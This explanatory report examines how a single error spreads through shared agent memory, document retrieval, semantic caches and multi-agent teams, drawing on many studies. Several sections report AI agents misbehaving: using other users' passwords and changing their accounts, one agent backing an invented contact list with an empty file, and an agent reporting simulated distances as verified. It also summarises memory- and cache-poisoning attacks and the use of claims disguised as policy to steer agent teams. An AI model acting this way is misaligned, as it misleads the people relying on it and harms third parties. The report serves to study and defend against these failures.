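# Fan-out amplification as a risk factor across AI failures

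## What is fan-out, and how does it turn one error into many?

Fan-out amplification is the growth in harm when an AI system copies one error into many places. Suppose a thousand AI assistants at a retailer read from a shared set of notes, and one note gives the refund period as 90 days when it is 30. Each assistant that reads the note may promise a customer a refund the retailer doesn't owe.

No settled literature uses the term. The nearest usage is in computer security, in the *Top 10 for Agentic Applications* from OWASP (2025), a non-profit that publishes lists of common software risks. Its entry on cascading failures, as quoted by the security vendor Adversa AI, "focuses on the propagation and amplification of faults rather than their origin" and concerns "measurable fan-out". The trade publication SC Media also uses the word in its account of the list. The rest of the evidence comes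 from research that uses other names and covers AI agents' memory, teams of agents, model-written training data, model supply chains, errors common to different systems, and regulation. Surveys of agent memory come close to the idea. *Always-On Agents* (2026) describes corrupt or stale records that cross from one user to another through shared stores, and *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) adds messages and files as paths.

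### The parts that carry copies

A language model is a program that produces text after learning patterns from a very large body of it. During training, the model makes predictions, and an algorithm measures each mistake and adjusts the model's weights, which are the strengths of the connections inside it. A saved set of weights is called a checkpoint, and anyone who has one can run it or train it further. Fine-tuning is further training on new data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, gives the example of a general model that developers train again on radiology images.

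In distillation, a developer trains one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher). According to the same assessment, some researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples from a stronger one. A flaw in a checkpoint can pass to the models that others build on it, and a teacher's mistakes can pass to its students through the text it generates.

An agent is a language model that plans and acts through tools over many steps. One design can run as many separate instances at once. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for the Australian government, point out that every instance then repeats the design's flaws, which doesn't happen in a workforce of people who think for themselves. Each instance works in its own context, which is one place where an AI system does its work: a conversation, an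 agent's run, one user's assistant, or a model that learned from shared data.

Agents also need to remember earlier work, so developers give them a store of text and a method of retrieving entries from it. *SMSR* (2026), a paper on defending agent memory, describes the usual retrieval procedure. Software turns the user's question into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, compares it with the lists for the stored entries, and places the few closest entries in the model's input ahead of the question. After most interactions, the agent writes a new entry. If many users share one store, an entry from one person's conversation can enter the model's input when anyone else later asks something similar.

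*No Attacker Needed* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with an agent that answers questions about medical records. One user asks how many patients there were last year and explains that "last year" means the past 12 months. The agent stores the exchange. Another user later asks the same question, meaning the calendar year, and the agent silently applies the stored definition and answers 2 when the right answer is 0. Nobody attacked the system, and the definition was correct for the user who gave it.

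### Copying, compounding, contagion and coincidence

People use the word "cascade" for several different processes, and it is easy to take evidence about one of them as evidence about another.

In fan-out, one item reaches many contexts directly. The retailer's assistants all make the same mistake, even without communicating with each other, because they all read the same line. Once somebody corrects the line, assistants that read it afterward get it right.

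An error can also grow worse along a single chain of steps without reaching anyone else. In *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, Neumann and Singh (2026) describe an employee who tells a workplace chatbot that they feel overwhelmed. A database adds the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late nights, a classifier from another company labels the combination a mental health crisis, and the exchange ends with a formal report. Each component makes the previous one's output worse, but there is only one employee and one report, so the fan-out is 1. Such chains can be long. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) traced errors through 95 failed agent runs and found a median of five recorded hops between where an error entered and where it showed.

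Contagion requires that the contexts an error reaches make new copies of it. If one of the assistants puts the wrong refund period in an email, and another assistant saves that email to a separate store, the saved email becomes a new source of the error, and correcting the original note is no longer enough to stop it spreading. In *From Spark to Fire* (2026), researchers planted an error in six frameworks for agent teams and counted the agents that adopted it. In five of the six, every agent eventually did. How far an error spreads over repeated rounds of copying depends on the reproduction number, which is the average number of further contexts that each affected context affects.

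Similar systems can also fail on the same cases without any copying between them. Fourteen shops that each write their own refund note from the same ambiguous law may all get it wrong. *Reading Right, Acting Wrong* (2026) reports something like this for 14 AI systems. In 141 test situations, all 14 had every fact right and still chose the wrong action, when no such situations were expected by chance. From the outside, correlated errors like these look just like fan-out, except that there is no bad entry to delete. The distinction is not always clear, because similar systems may have learned from the same data or descend from the same checkpoint, in which case the copying happened earlier.

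Real incidents mix these processes. Reid and colleagues recount one from mid-2025 in the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a chat and a file system. OpenAI's o3 model invented a contact list of 93 people and asked Anthropic's Claude Sonnet to look it up. Sonnet created an empty file under the list's name instead of pointing out that there was no list, and every agent that later found the file took it as proof that the list was real. The error spread from o3's claim to Sonnet's file by contagion, because Sonnet made a new carrier for it, and then spread by fan-out from that one file to the agents that found it.

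### Counting the affected contexts

Write F for the fan-out, the number of contexts that receive or read a copy of one item. Write q for the adoption probability, the chance that a context which receives an error acts on it or repeats it. The amplification factor A is the expected number of contexts affected each time an error arises. For a single round of copying,

A = F × q

If a thousand assistants read the refund note and 60% of them rely on it, A is 600. The formula holds whether or not the assistants decide independently, because averages add up either way. So q only has to be the average chance of relying on the error across the contexts that receive it.

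Yang and colleagues measured something close to q. They kept only tasks that their agent got right without another user's entry, then added the entry to the shared memory or conversation. The output changed in 57% to 71% of runs, depending on the dataset. The researchers had picked tasks related to the entry, though. The proportion would be much lower across everyone with access to a store, because most questions would never retrieve the entry. The agent also ran on GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and newer models may behave differently.

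Expected harm over a period, say a month, is then

expected harm = (rate at which errors arise) × A × (harm per affected context)

This is the ordinary rule that risk depends on likelihood and severity, with severity split into how many contexts an error affects and how badly it affects each. If two wrong notes enter the retailer's store each month, A is 600, and each affected conversation costs $5 to fix, the expected cost is $6,000 a month. If only one assistant read those notes, the expected cost would be $6 a month.

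Experimental evidence supports the idea that reach matters this much, though it comes from teams of agents rather than separate users. In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) gave agent teams questions whose answers depend on facts from several documents, and planted factual errors in the material. Average accuracy fell by 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model, when an error went into the input that the agents shared, and by about 2 to 4 points when it went to a single agent. The comparison covered six ways of organising a team and three models. It does not isolate F, because a shared error gives more agents the wrong fact and also leaves fewer with a clean version they could use to correct the others. Either change could account for part of the gap.

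F usually grows until someone notices the error and corrects it. If 50 conversations a day use the refund note, F is 100 after two days and 1,000 after twenty, and the expected harm per error grows tenfold with it. Errors that raise no alarm go uncorrected the longest, and Yang and colleagues found that contamination often produced a wrong answer with no sign of a problem. An error can also persist after someone notices it. People in the AI Village repeatedly told the agents that the contact list did not exist, but four agents still spent four days looking for it. How easily an error can be corrected also depends on where it is stored. A retailer can edit a note in a minute, but a developer cannot recall a checkpoint after releasing it for download.

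### One shared error or a thousand separate ones

Sharing a component doesn't necessarily make failures more common. Suppose a thousand contexts each rely on a component with a 1% chance of erring in any given week. Each context could have its own component that errs independently of the others, or all thousand could share a single component and fail together when it errs.

| | Separate components | One shared component |
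|---|---|---|
| Average failures per week | 10 | 10 |
| Standard deviation | about 3 | about 100 |
| Chance of a week with no failures | 0.004% | 99% |
| Chance that all thousand fail | effectively zero | 1% |

Both arrangements average 1,000 × 0.01 = 10 failures a week. The standard deviation, which measures how far a typical week strays from the average, is √(1,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about 3.1, for separate components and 1,000 × √(0.01 × 0.99), or about 99.5, for the shared component. Separate components would produce 30 or more failures in a week less than once in a million weeks, while the shared component produces a thousand failures in a week about once every two years.

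In the formula, sharing multiplied A by a thousand and divided the number of places where an error could arise by a thousand, so the product did not change. But copying raises the harm from each error, and with it the chance of a very large loss.

Sharing can still raise or lower the average. A retailer that maintains one note instead of a thousand has time to check it properly, which lowers the rate at which errors arise. Sharing can also spread an error to people who would otherwise have been fine, as it did for the later users in the experiment by Yang and colleagues. That experiment could only count harm, because it used tasks that the agent already got right alone and so left out any that the agent would have got right only with shared memory.

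Most real arrangements lie somewhere between the two columns. If the failures of any two contexts have a correlation of ρ (0 for independence, 1 when they always fail together), the variance, which is the square of the standard deviation, is

N × p × (1 − p) × [1 + (N − 1) × ρ]

where N is the number of contexts and p is the chance that each one fails. With N at 1,000 and p at 1%, a correlation of just 0.01 raises the standard deviation from about 3 to about 10. Nobody who compared two assistants side by side would be likely to notice a link that weak, yet across a thousand of them it more than triples the spread.

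How much the spread matters depends on how losses add up. If a wrong refund costs $5 and nothing else, a large retailer has little reason to care whether its ten failures a week arrive steadily or in a lump every two years. A support desk might care, since it routinely handles ten complaints a week but not a thousand in a morning. When the harm to each context rises with the number affected at the same time, a formula that assumes a fixed harm per context understates the harm from sharing a component. A shared component's error rate is also harder to learn. With separate components, a 1% error rate becomes apparent within a week or so, but a shared component with the same rate will usually run for months without a failure and look sound.

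## How does one bad entry in a shared memory or cache reach many users?

An error is easiest to follow from start to finish in a store of text that many assistants read. Suppose one of the retailer's assistants misreads a policy page and saves to the store the note that gives the refund period as 90 days. A week later, a customer asks about returning a toaster. The retrieval software selects the note because it is close in meaning to the question and adds it to the model's input, and the model promises the customer 90 days. After the chat, the assistant may save a new entry recording that promise.

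The error stays in one place until the retrieval step. From then on, the note can match any number of later questions, and each match adds one to F. A model can read the note without acting on it, so q may be well below 1.

### Shared memory

A bad entry can be written without anyone intending harm. Yang and colleagues devised 34 conventions that made sense for the user who introduced them. Of these, 25 were for an agent that queries two hospital databases and 9 were for an agent in a simulated Slack workspace. The hospital agent retrieved past entries from a memory, while the Slack agent saw every user's messages in one running history. The researchers paired each convention with up to three related tasks from other users and ran each pair three times.

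In one Slack case, a user agreed with the agent that the #general channel was only for official announcements. Another user later asked the agent to post a survey in the channel with the most members. That was #general, but the agent posted the survey in #random, which halved its audience. Redefinitions like this one changed the output in 59% to 89% of runs. Rules about rounding or formatting changed the output in about two-thirds of runs on the hospital databases but only 20% on Slack, where a formatting habit rarely makes a message wrong.

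The researchers also tried having a model rewrite each entry before storing it, to remove anything specific to its user. Contamination on Slack fell from 57% to 6%. On the hospital databases it fell only from 71% to 33% and from 60% to 41%, because those entries contained program code. The rewriting removed the description of the convention but left the code that applied it.

Yang and colleagues chose tasks that were likely to go wrong, so Liu and colleagues (2026) measured retrieval and action separately in *Whose Credential Is It?*. They filled a shared memory with 763 logins belonging to 99 simulated users of everyday apps, then gave agents tasks on behalf of one user at a time. For 84.7% of the apps that a task needed, the five retrieved notes included another user's password. This figure ranged from 29% to nearly 100% across 54 configurations of the memory and search. Only splitting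 the memory by user removed the problem.

Yet the agents hardly ever used those passwords. DeepSeek Flash acted in another person's account in none of 60 runs, or in 3 of 60 when the notes read as facts about the current user. Claude Sonnet 5 did so in none of 30. The researchers write the chance of harm as a product:

P(harm) = P(exposed) × P(uses it, if exposed) × P(account changes, if used)

F is the exposure term summed over everyone's tasks, and q is the chance of use. As So and colleagues point out, an evaluation that counts only exposure in effect sets q to 1, which makes almost every shared store look unsafe.

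q was not always low, though. The researchers ran a stress test in which the memory lacked the user's own password for an app and offered a single one, somebody else's, as if it were the user's record. All seven models, including GPT-6 Sol, used it in 80% to 94% of runs, and they changed the other person's account in up to 43%. When the researchers put the right password next to the wrong one, misuse fell from 31 runs in 35 to 1 for DeepSeek and to 0 for Sonnet.

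This, the older model and the hand-picked tasks probably explain much of the gap between the near-zero rates here and the 57% to 71% that Yang and colleagues found. A password comes with a username that may look wrong, and the agents could look up the right one. The refund note is much more like a convention about what "last year" means, which has no name attached and isn't contradicted by anything else in the model's input.

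When each note about a password named its owner in the sentence, misuse fell from 92 of 305 paired runs to 1. Labels seem less dependable for preferences. In *Learning from Others, Acting for You* (2026), agents saw other users' preferences with the source marked and were told to treat them only as weak hints, but they still sometimes applied them. One such preference was another customer's habit of ordering the same drink hot.

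Whether an error persists also depends on what kind of error it is. In the tests of 20 models in *Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems*, the models tended to correct false facts that conflicted with what they had learned in training. A model is unlikely to have learned one shop's refund period, so it probably can't correct a note that gets it wrong.

Attackers can exploit the same steps. AgentPoison and PoisonedRAG showed, on models that are now old, that planted entries could steer an agent or a question-answering system. *Hidden in Memory* planted material in documents and web pages to get newer assistants to save false memories about their users. GPT-5.5 saved them in up to 99.8% of attempts and Kimi-K2.6 in up to 95%. The saved memories led to the action the attacker wanted in 60% to 89% of evaluations. Each memory was about one user, so F is the number of that user's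 later conversations. The same entry in a shared store could reach anyone who asks a matching question.

An entry can multiply at the last step, when the assistant saves a new entry based on it. If the assistant saves "confirmed 90-day refund with customer", the store holds two entries that agree, and a later search may return both. The error then looks like a fact with a second source. Summaries make this worse because they tend to leave out where the information came from and any doubts about it. In work cited by So and colleagues, consolidating old memories turned hearsay into confident-sounding facts. *State Contamination in Memory-Augmented LLM Agents* (2026) uses the term "memory laundering" for contaminated text that an agent summarises and later reuses. Users can reinforce an error without knowing it. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* describes agents that assume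 something about a user, get a reply that goes along with it, and store the reply as further support. An entry can also spread outside the store in a file that someone's private assistant then reads.

### Measurements on a live memory service

Most of this evidence comes from simulations. In *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Margalit, Cohen-Inger and colleagues (2026) tested MemClaw, a commercial service that stores memories for groups of agents, or "fleets". Some of the researchers work for the company that runs MemClaw, so the test was not independent, although they report several unflattering results.

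They name four ways for such a memory to fail:

- Unauthorized leakage: an agent retrieves an entry it has no right to see.
- Stale propagation: an update doesn't reach every agent, and some go on using the old version.
- Contradiction persistence: two incompatible entries stay in the store and agents can retrieve either.
- Provenance collapse: nobody can trace an entry back to whoever wrote it.

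To test for leakage, the researchers set up four fleets of six agents, and one agent in each fleet stored two secrets. Every agent then searched for every secret. Of 164 searches that should have found nothing, 72 (44%) returned the secret, because the filter by fleet only partly worked. Fetching an entry directly by its identifier was worse, because the software checked only which customer account a request came from, not which agent made it. An agent with access only to its own fleet could therefore read another fleet's entry. The company fixed this flaw the next day, and 36 repeat attempts all failed. Leakage through search seems to vary with the set-up, since in another experiment agents from outside a fleet found none of its facts in 80 tries.

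Leakage raises F beyond what the designers intended, but most fan-out in a service like this comes from sharing that works as intended. Agents in the same fleet found a stored fact in 117 of 120 attempts. In a separate timing test on eight facts, a new entry appeared in the first search after the write, typically within 0.8 seconds. A wrong entry is therefore available to the whole fleet almost as soon as it is written. Anyone who wants to check entries before other agents read them has to do so before the write goes through.

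The results on contradictions matter most for how long an error lasts. When the service accepted two conflicting entries, it marked the older one as outdated in all 90 cases. But a filter had already rejected 206 of the test's 400 entries as duplicates. Some of those rejections came from repetitive wording in the test itself. The rest point to a real design problem, since a correction usually looks much like the entry it corrects. "Refunds within 30 days" differs from "refunds within 90 days" by one character, so a filter that discards near-duplicates may discard the correction and keep the error.

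The researchers built 50 chains of four entries, each entry derived from the one before, and tracing recovered every chain with the correct writers. However, their test software recorded the links between entries, so the result shows that the service preserves such records when they exist, but agents working on their own may not create them.

### Document collections, and the entries nobody reads

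Many organisations let a model search a collection of documents that software has split into short passages. Errors enter with the documents or during their preparation. A wrong answer doesn't automatically become a new entry, because users usually can't write to the collection. *RAGPulse* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a university's system for questions about its policies, which has served more than 40,000 students and staff. Its material comes from departments, uploads and web crawlers, and language models tidy the text and divide it into passages. A wrong deadline could enter at any of these points.

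Retrieval also does not favour true passages over false ones. The search compares meanings, and surface features such as exact wording can skew the results. *Collapse of Dense Retrievers* (2025) constructed a test that combined several of these weaknesses, and the retrieval software ranked a poisoned document above the one with the real evidence in 100% of cases. That is a worst case, not a typical rate, but it illustrates that a high ranking is weak evidence of accuracy.

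Usage data suggest that most entries are rarely read, so most errors may have no effect, but a few entries are used heavily. In the university's system, Wang and colleagues found that many different requests drew on the same small set of passages, while the software retrieved the vast majority much less often. *Cache-Craft* (Agarwal, Sundaresan and colleagues, 2025) measured use of the most popular passages in a production system that answers questions about business software. The top 5% of passages figured in 60% of requests, and 94% of repeat use was across different users.

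Access is also uneven in other collections, to varying degrees. According to *ContextPilot* (2025), the most-read 20% of documents accounted for 50% to 79% of retrievals on three research datasets. *VectorLiteRAG* (2025) reports that the busiest 20% of clusters of related entries received nearly 60% of accesses on an encyclopedia dataset and over 93% on a set of search-engine queries.

A made-up example helps to see what unevenness does to the risk. Suppose a collection has 1,000 passages and the model reads passages 10,000 times a month, with 60% of the reads going to 50 popular ones. Each popular passage gets 120 reads and each of the others about 4. If an error is equally likely to land on any passage, then

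average F = 0.05 × 120 + 0.95 × 4.2 ≈ 10

which is exactly what it would be if every passage were read equally often. So the objection is right about the typical error and wrong about the average. Nineteen errors in twenty reach about four contexts a month, while the twentieth reaches 120, and that small group accounts for 60% of the expected exposure. A retailer that looked at a handful of past errors and found them harmless would have learned very little about the next one.

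Errors may not be spread randomly across passages. More people see a popular passage, so someone may notice a mistake in it sooner. But an attacker will choose a topic that people ask about. These figures come from research on saving computing time, not on errors, so it remains unclear which effect is larger.

Popularity can also come from the search method. Retrieval software represents each text as a point in a space with hundreds of dimensions, and in such spaces a few points end up close to a great many others. *High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces* (2026) explains that these entries can turn up in the results for many unrelated questions. Song and Cai (2026), in *Heavy-Tailed Memory Traces in Long-Horizon Language Agents*, found a similar concentration in agents that explored simulated worlds. The top 10% of memories received 43.8% of accesses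 when a language model controlled the agent and 47.7% when the agent moved at random. Turning retrieval off reduced a standard measure of inequality in access by a third to nearly a half. An entry can therefore have a large F without being especially useful to anyone.

### Semantic caches

A semantic cache saves money by answering some questions without running the model. The software scores how similar each new question is to earlier ones, and if the best score is above a threshold, the user gets the stored answer to the earlier question. Otherwise the model writes a new answer, which the cache stores. *Similarity Is Not Validity* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) reports that Amazon, Microsoft and Alibaba support semantic caching on their cloud platforms. It also identifies the main difference from document retrieval, which is that a cached answer goes straight to the user, whereas a model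 still reads a retrieved passage and might notice something wrong with it. Every context that receives a cached error therefore repeats it, so in the formula q is 1 and A equals F.

A shared cache can store a false answer and return it to everyone who asks the same question. It can also return a correct answer to someone who asked a different question. *Synchronous Verified Semantic Caching* (Xin and Abouelseoud, 2026) gives the example of "How do I pause my subscription" and "How do I cancel my subscription", which score as very similar but need different answers.

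The threshold controls how often this happens. Xin and Abouelseoud replayed 60,000 conversational questions, many of them deliberate paraphrases, through a cache at different thresholds. The table applies their rates to a service with 100,000 questions a day, and assumes that each model call costs one cent and that fresh answers are always right.

| Similarity threshold | Answers from the cache | Wrong answers | Daily model bill |
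|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 99,700 | 11,400 | $3 |
| 0.97 | 72,800 | 5,160 | $272 |
| 0.99 | 36,100 | 2,680 | $639 |
| No cache | 0 | 0 | $1,000 |

Raising the setting from 0.80 to 0.97 costs $269 a day and avoids 6,240 wrong answers, or about 4 cents for each. Raising it again to 0.99 costs another $367 and avoids 2,480 more, or about 15 cents for each. The stricter setting reduces errors mostly because fewer answers come from the cache, since the share of cached answers that are wrong stays at about 7%. Each cached answer saves one cent, so at that error rate the cache is worthwhile only if a mistake costs less than about 14 cents. If a wrong refund costs $5, the retailer would be better off with no cache.

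These error rates are probably too high, as Xin and Abouelseoud warn, because people who checked the dataset's labels found them unreliable for very similar questions. But even at a tenth of the measured rate, the retailer would lose 3.5 cents for each cent it saved. The cache had more trouble with a set of 150,000 short search queries, where it gave a wrong answer to 34% of all requests at a threshold of 0.80 and to 4.7% at 0.97.

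The threshold also determines how far a single bad entry spreads. The cache returns a stored answer for every later question that scores above the threshold, so lowering it sends a false answer to more questions and also lets in more mismatches. Attackers have exploited this in commercial caches by getting a harmful answer stored under a question similar to one that other people ask. Zhang and colleagues built a defence that blocked 82% to 98% of such entries while rejecting 5% of legitimate ones.

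Designers have tried to avoid the trade-off. *TweakLLM* (2025) has a small model adapt the stored answer to the new question instead of reusing it word for word. Xin and Abouelseoud tried a small model that checks doubtful matches before the cache serves them. Without extra training, the checking model did worse on search queries than raising the threshold, but after training on examples from each dataset, it did better than the threshold at all 18 settings they tested.

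Better checking doesn't necessarily mean fewer errors, because operators can use the improvement to serve more answers from storage instead. In *Semantic Caches for LLM Web Services Leave Their Error Budget Unspent*, Cui, Ma and Tang (2026) studied vCache, a cache whose operator sets a maximum share of wrong answers. They found that it made only 12% to 55% of the errors it was allowed, and designed a replacement that makes more of the permitted errors and serves 40% more answers from storage. Such a limit counts wrong answers as a share of all questions, so it treats a hundred unrelated mistakes the same as one false answer that a hundred people received.

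## How does one agent's error become a whole team's error?

Agents in a team work on one task and read what the others have just written, so a mistake can pass from agent to agent within minutes. Assistants that share a store, by contrast, may never communicate with each other. How far a mistake spreads through a team depends largely on which agents read whose work.

Suppose the retailer has four agents write a guide to its returns policy, and one of them misreads the refund period as 90 days. Developers commonly arrange such a team in one of four ways:

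- Chain: a researcher passes notes to a writer, who passes a draft to an editor, and so on. The error can reach every agent after the one that made it, but none before.
- Coordinator with workers: the workers report to a coordinator, which also gives them their instructions. A worker's error reaches the others only if the coordinator repeats it, while the coordinator's own error can go to everyone.
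- Shared board: every agent reads every message, as in a group chat or on the message board that OpenAI's agents used in July 2026. Any agent's error reaches all the others at once.
- Peer network: each agent exchanges messages with some of the others. An error may need several rounds to cross the team, and an agent that hears different things from two neighbours has a chance to notice.

In a team of four, a worker's message therefore has a fan-out of 1 under a coordinator and 3 on a shared board.

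### One false claim in six teams

*From Spark to Fire* tested six agent-team frameworks by adding a false claim to the standing instructions of the first agent to act in each. The claim was a plausible but out-of-date notice that a data source had moved. The researchers counted an agent as affected if its output repeated the claim or relied on it, but not if the agent rejected it.

In the two chains, the claim spread one agent at a time. In the two teams with coordinators, it reached the workers as soon as the coordinator repeated it. The last two frameworks, which the researchers class as peer networks, work like shared boards because they show every message to every agent, and the claim reached everyone within three messages. The claim affected every agent in all the frameworks except a chain built with LangChain, where it affected 89% on average. The teams had only three or four agents,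 but they included reviewers and quality checkers, who did not reliably stop the claim.

The researchers then changed where the claim entered the coordinated teams. When it started with the coordinator, it affected 100% of agents in both frameworks. When it started with a worker, it affected 9.7% in LangGraph and 15.9% in CrewAI. One agent in a team of four is 25%, so even the worker that received the claim apparently didn't repeat it in many runs. In LangGraph, this is likely because the coordinator chooses which worker acts next and may never have chosen that one.

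The high rates are also partly due to how the claim arrived. Developers train models to follow their standing instructions, so a claim placed in those instructions carries more authority than a message from another agent. When the researchers sent false claims as ordinary messages, few affected the team's final output, although MetaGPT accepted them in 47% of runs on one set of maths and logic problems. When they disguised the claims as company policy or an emergency security fix, the share of runs with a corrupted result rose to 77–100% in five frameworks and 32–52% in CrewAI.

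The disguise changed q, the chance that an agent accepts what it reads, without changing the layout. Everyday mistakes have no forged policy behind them, so 100% is probably too high for them. But an agent that reports a misreading as its own finding may be more convincing than a stray message, so the rates for plain claims may be too low. CrewAI's results also show that two teams with the same layout can behave very differently.

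### What the 17.2× figure measures

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, found the least "error amplification" in teams with a coordinator, which seems odd if a coordinator is the worst place for an error. They tested 260 combinations of model, task and team layout, with the same tools and computing budget for each layout. They put error amplification at 17.2× for workers that never communicate, 7.8× for peers that debate and 4.4× for workers under a coordinator, compared with 1× for a single agent.

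Single agents failed at 53.4% of tasks on average. Workers that never communicated failed at 63.0%, which is 1.18 times as often, and teams with a coordinator failed at 53.7%, practically the same as a single agent. The 17.2× figure therefore can't mean 17 times as many failures, because doubling the single-agent rate would already exceed 100%.

These teams had only three workers, so one error did not reach 17 agents. The workers could not read each other's messages, so a worker's error could affect at most two contexts, its own and the one that combined the answers. The amplification factor A therefore could not exceed 2.

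Simple probability also rules out a 17-fold rise. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) proves that n workers whose errors are independent can raise the chance of failure at most n-fold. If each of three workers has a 10% chance of spoiling its part of a job, and one spoiled part ruins the whole, the job fails with probability

1 − 0.9³ = 27.1%

which is 2.7 times the rate for one worker. For three workers the ratio can never exceed 3.

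In the revised version of their paper, Kim and colleagues call the figure a "trace-level" factor. They estimated it from the text in records of the agents' work to measure how coordination failures compound. They then applied one value per layout to all six sets of tasks. The figure is closer to an estimate of the extra work those failures cause than to a count of wrong answers, and in their statistical model it did not significantly predict success on its own (p = 0.66). A is the number of contexts each error affects, so 17.2 is not a substitute for it in the formula.

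Their figures for factual errors are smaller and easier to interpret. Agents that checked each other's work, through a coordinator or debate, made 22.7% fewer factual errors on average than single agents. The reduction was largest, at 31.4%, on financial questions, where numbers are easy to compare. Agents that worked without communicating made 4.6% more factual errors than single agents.

### Why a coordinator can both stop and spread errors

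The errors in the two studies start in different places. Kim and colleagues tested coordinators that cross-check their workers' reasoning before combining it, so one worker's error spreads only if the coordinator misses it. In the worst case in *From Spark to Fire*, the false claim started with the coordinator, and no agent was responsible for checking the coordinator's instructions.

The LangGraph results give a rough idea of how the two effects compare. In a team of one coordinator and three workers, an error that starts with the coordinator affects 4 agents. One that starts with a worker affects 9.7% of 4, or about 0.39. If all four agents make errors equally often, the average error affects

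(4 + 3 × 0.39) / 4 ≈ 1.3 agents

On a shared board where all the agents believe every error, the average harm would be 4. A coordinator therefore lowers the average harm by about two-thirds, even though its own errors account for 77% of the harm that remains. The board would become safer only if the coordinator erred almost four times as often as the other agents. This calculation somewhat overstates the board's harm, since agents that read everything can also contradict each other.

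Comparing workers' answers helps only if the workers make errors independently. Suppose three workers each look up the refund period, and each has a 10% chance of misreading it. Two or more will be wrong only 2.8% of the time, so a coordinator that goes with the majority will nearly always get the right answer. But if the coordinator first tells all three, wrongly, that the period is 90 days, they may well all agree, and their agreement will look like confirmation. The shared errors in the experiment by Yu and colleagues could be mistaken for confirmation in the same way.

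Coordinators also broadcast errors that nobody planted. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* includes 59 failed runs by teams in which a manager assembles a group of specialists. In 10 of those runs, the manager gave the group a garbled version of the task or a different task, and the specialists answered a question that the user had not asked. Comparing their answers would not have revealed the error, because a specialist would have needed to see the user's original request to notice it.

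A coordinator that catches errors may still not be worth having. The coordinated teams that Kim and colleagues tested took about 28 turns per task, compared with 7 for a single agent. On financial analysis, where workers could research separate questions at the same time, coordination raised the success rate from 35% to 63%. On a crafting task in Minecraft, where each step depends on the one before, coordination lowered the success rate from 57% to 28%, because the agents used their limited budget to coordinate instead of doing the task. The newest models in the main experiments, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, were from 2025, so these rates may be out of date.

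### Errors that become harder to recognise

An agent late in a chain often can't check the first agent's work, because it never sees the sources. Singh and Pawar (2026), in *The Hallucination Snowball*, tested this with four agents that turned company filings into short financial reports. A researcher agent extracted the figures, an analyst calculated changes and ratios, a writer turned them into prose, and a reviewer checked the result for consistency. After the researcher agent finished, Singh and Pawar altered 346 figures, changing dollar amounts and other large numbers by 15% to 40%, and percentages by 3 to 12 points.

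In their example, Boeing's cost of goods sold is misstated as $71.2 billion instead of $63.1 billion. The analyst uses the false number to calculate an annual rise of 8.3%, the writer attributes the rise to supply chain problems, and the reviewer approves the analysis as well reasoned. Anyone with the filing could have found the original mistake by looking up one number, but a reader of the finished analysis has to question an explanation and work backwards through a calculation to find it.

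The researchers asked GPT-4o to look for suspicious claims at each stage, without access to the filings. It spotted 72.0% of the errors in the researcher agent's output, 60.4% in the analyst's, 53.2% in the writer's and 50.9% in the final report. Most of the decline came in the first two handoffs, as figures became calculations and then prose. The reviewer changed little, so the errors were only slightly harder to find in the final report.

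Newer models find more errors at the start. Qwen3.5 found 87% of those in the researcher's output. But all the models Singh and Pawar compared had more trouble with dollar amounts than with percentages, because a wrong dollar amount can be plausible for a large company. A 90-day refund period is plausible in the same way.

Some errors also disappear along the way. In a version of the chain with no checks, about 39% of the false figures did not reach the final report. That rose to 84% when a program compared the agents' figures with the correct ones after every handoff and passed on corrections. Running the same program only at the end was barely better than having no checks.

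Singh and Pawar conclude that the timing of a team's checks matters more than whether it checks at all. Their experiment doesn't quite establish that, because the program at the end could only flag errors, so it could hardly have reduced the number that survived. Their claim that 89% of errors escape the last handoff is also doubtful, since the percentage appears to include errors that earlier checks had already removed. The better evidence for checking early is that the first check caught 75.4% of the errors and all three together caught only 76.9%. A retailer's checks would probably catch fewer, because its software wouldn't have the correct answers in advance.

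In about a third of the cases where the program caught an error, the next agent dropped the false figure without replacing it with the right one, which left a gap in the report. For teams with a shared memory, Singh and Pawar also recommend checking results before agents store them.

### Evidence that nobody uses

Errors often survive even when the team has evidence of them. In 68 of the 95 failed runs (72%) in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, an observation or message contradicted the error before the run failed. In 60 of those 68 (88%), no agent acted on this evidence. Most often, the evidence was in an agent's input and the agent never mentioned it. In 19 runs, an agent acknowledged the evidence but carried on regardless. One agent assigned to verify a list of gyms noted that the distances were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

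Noticing a problem didn't help much either. An agent or a tool flagged one in 31% of the runs, and teams often responded by trying again or making a new plan, but no response fully removed the error. Typically, the new plan changed the next action but still relied on the false belief that had caused the problem, so the problem came back in another form.

These percentages describe only failures. A team that used the contradicting evidence and recovered would not be in the sample, so 88% is not the rate at which teams in general ignore contradictions. A language model labelled the runs, and the researchers did not check its judgments about evidence against human judgments. But the basic pattern also appears in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), which counts 1,430 records in which agents mishandled evidence or the output of a tool. Agents ignored a relevant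 result or failed to share it with those who needed it in 300 of these records, and they misread a result in only 14.

### Blocking a claim between agents

An error may be hard to correct because later work comes to depend on it. If an engineer has already written code for the wrong data source, a correction conflicts with the code as well as with the original claim. *From Spark to Fire* calls this "consensus inertia", but its evidence is thin. The researchers intervened at step 2, 4 or 6 and found that 1.0, 2.9 and 3.9 rounds of contaminated work, respectively, had built up by then. That number is bound to rise with delay, and it does not measure whether late corrections fail more often.

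Their defence is software that sits between the agents and records where each claim came from. It splits every message into single claims and compares each one with those it has confirmed. If a claim follows from the confirmed ones, the software passes it on. If a claim contradicts them, the software holds back the message and returns it to the sender for a rewrite. Many claims do neither. The fast setting forwards these with a warning label, the balanced setting verifies those from coordinators and other agents whose output many others rely on, and the strict setting verifies them all.

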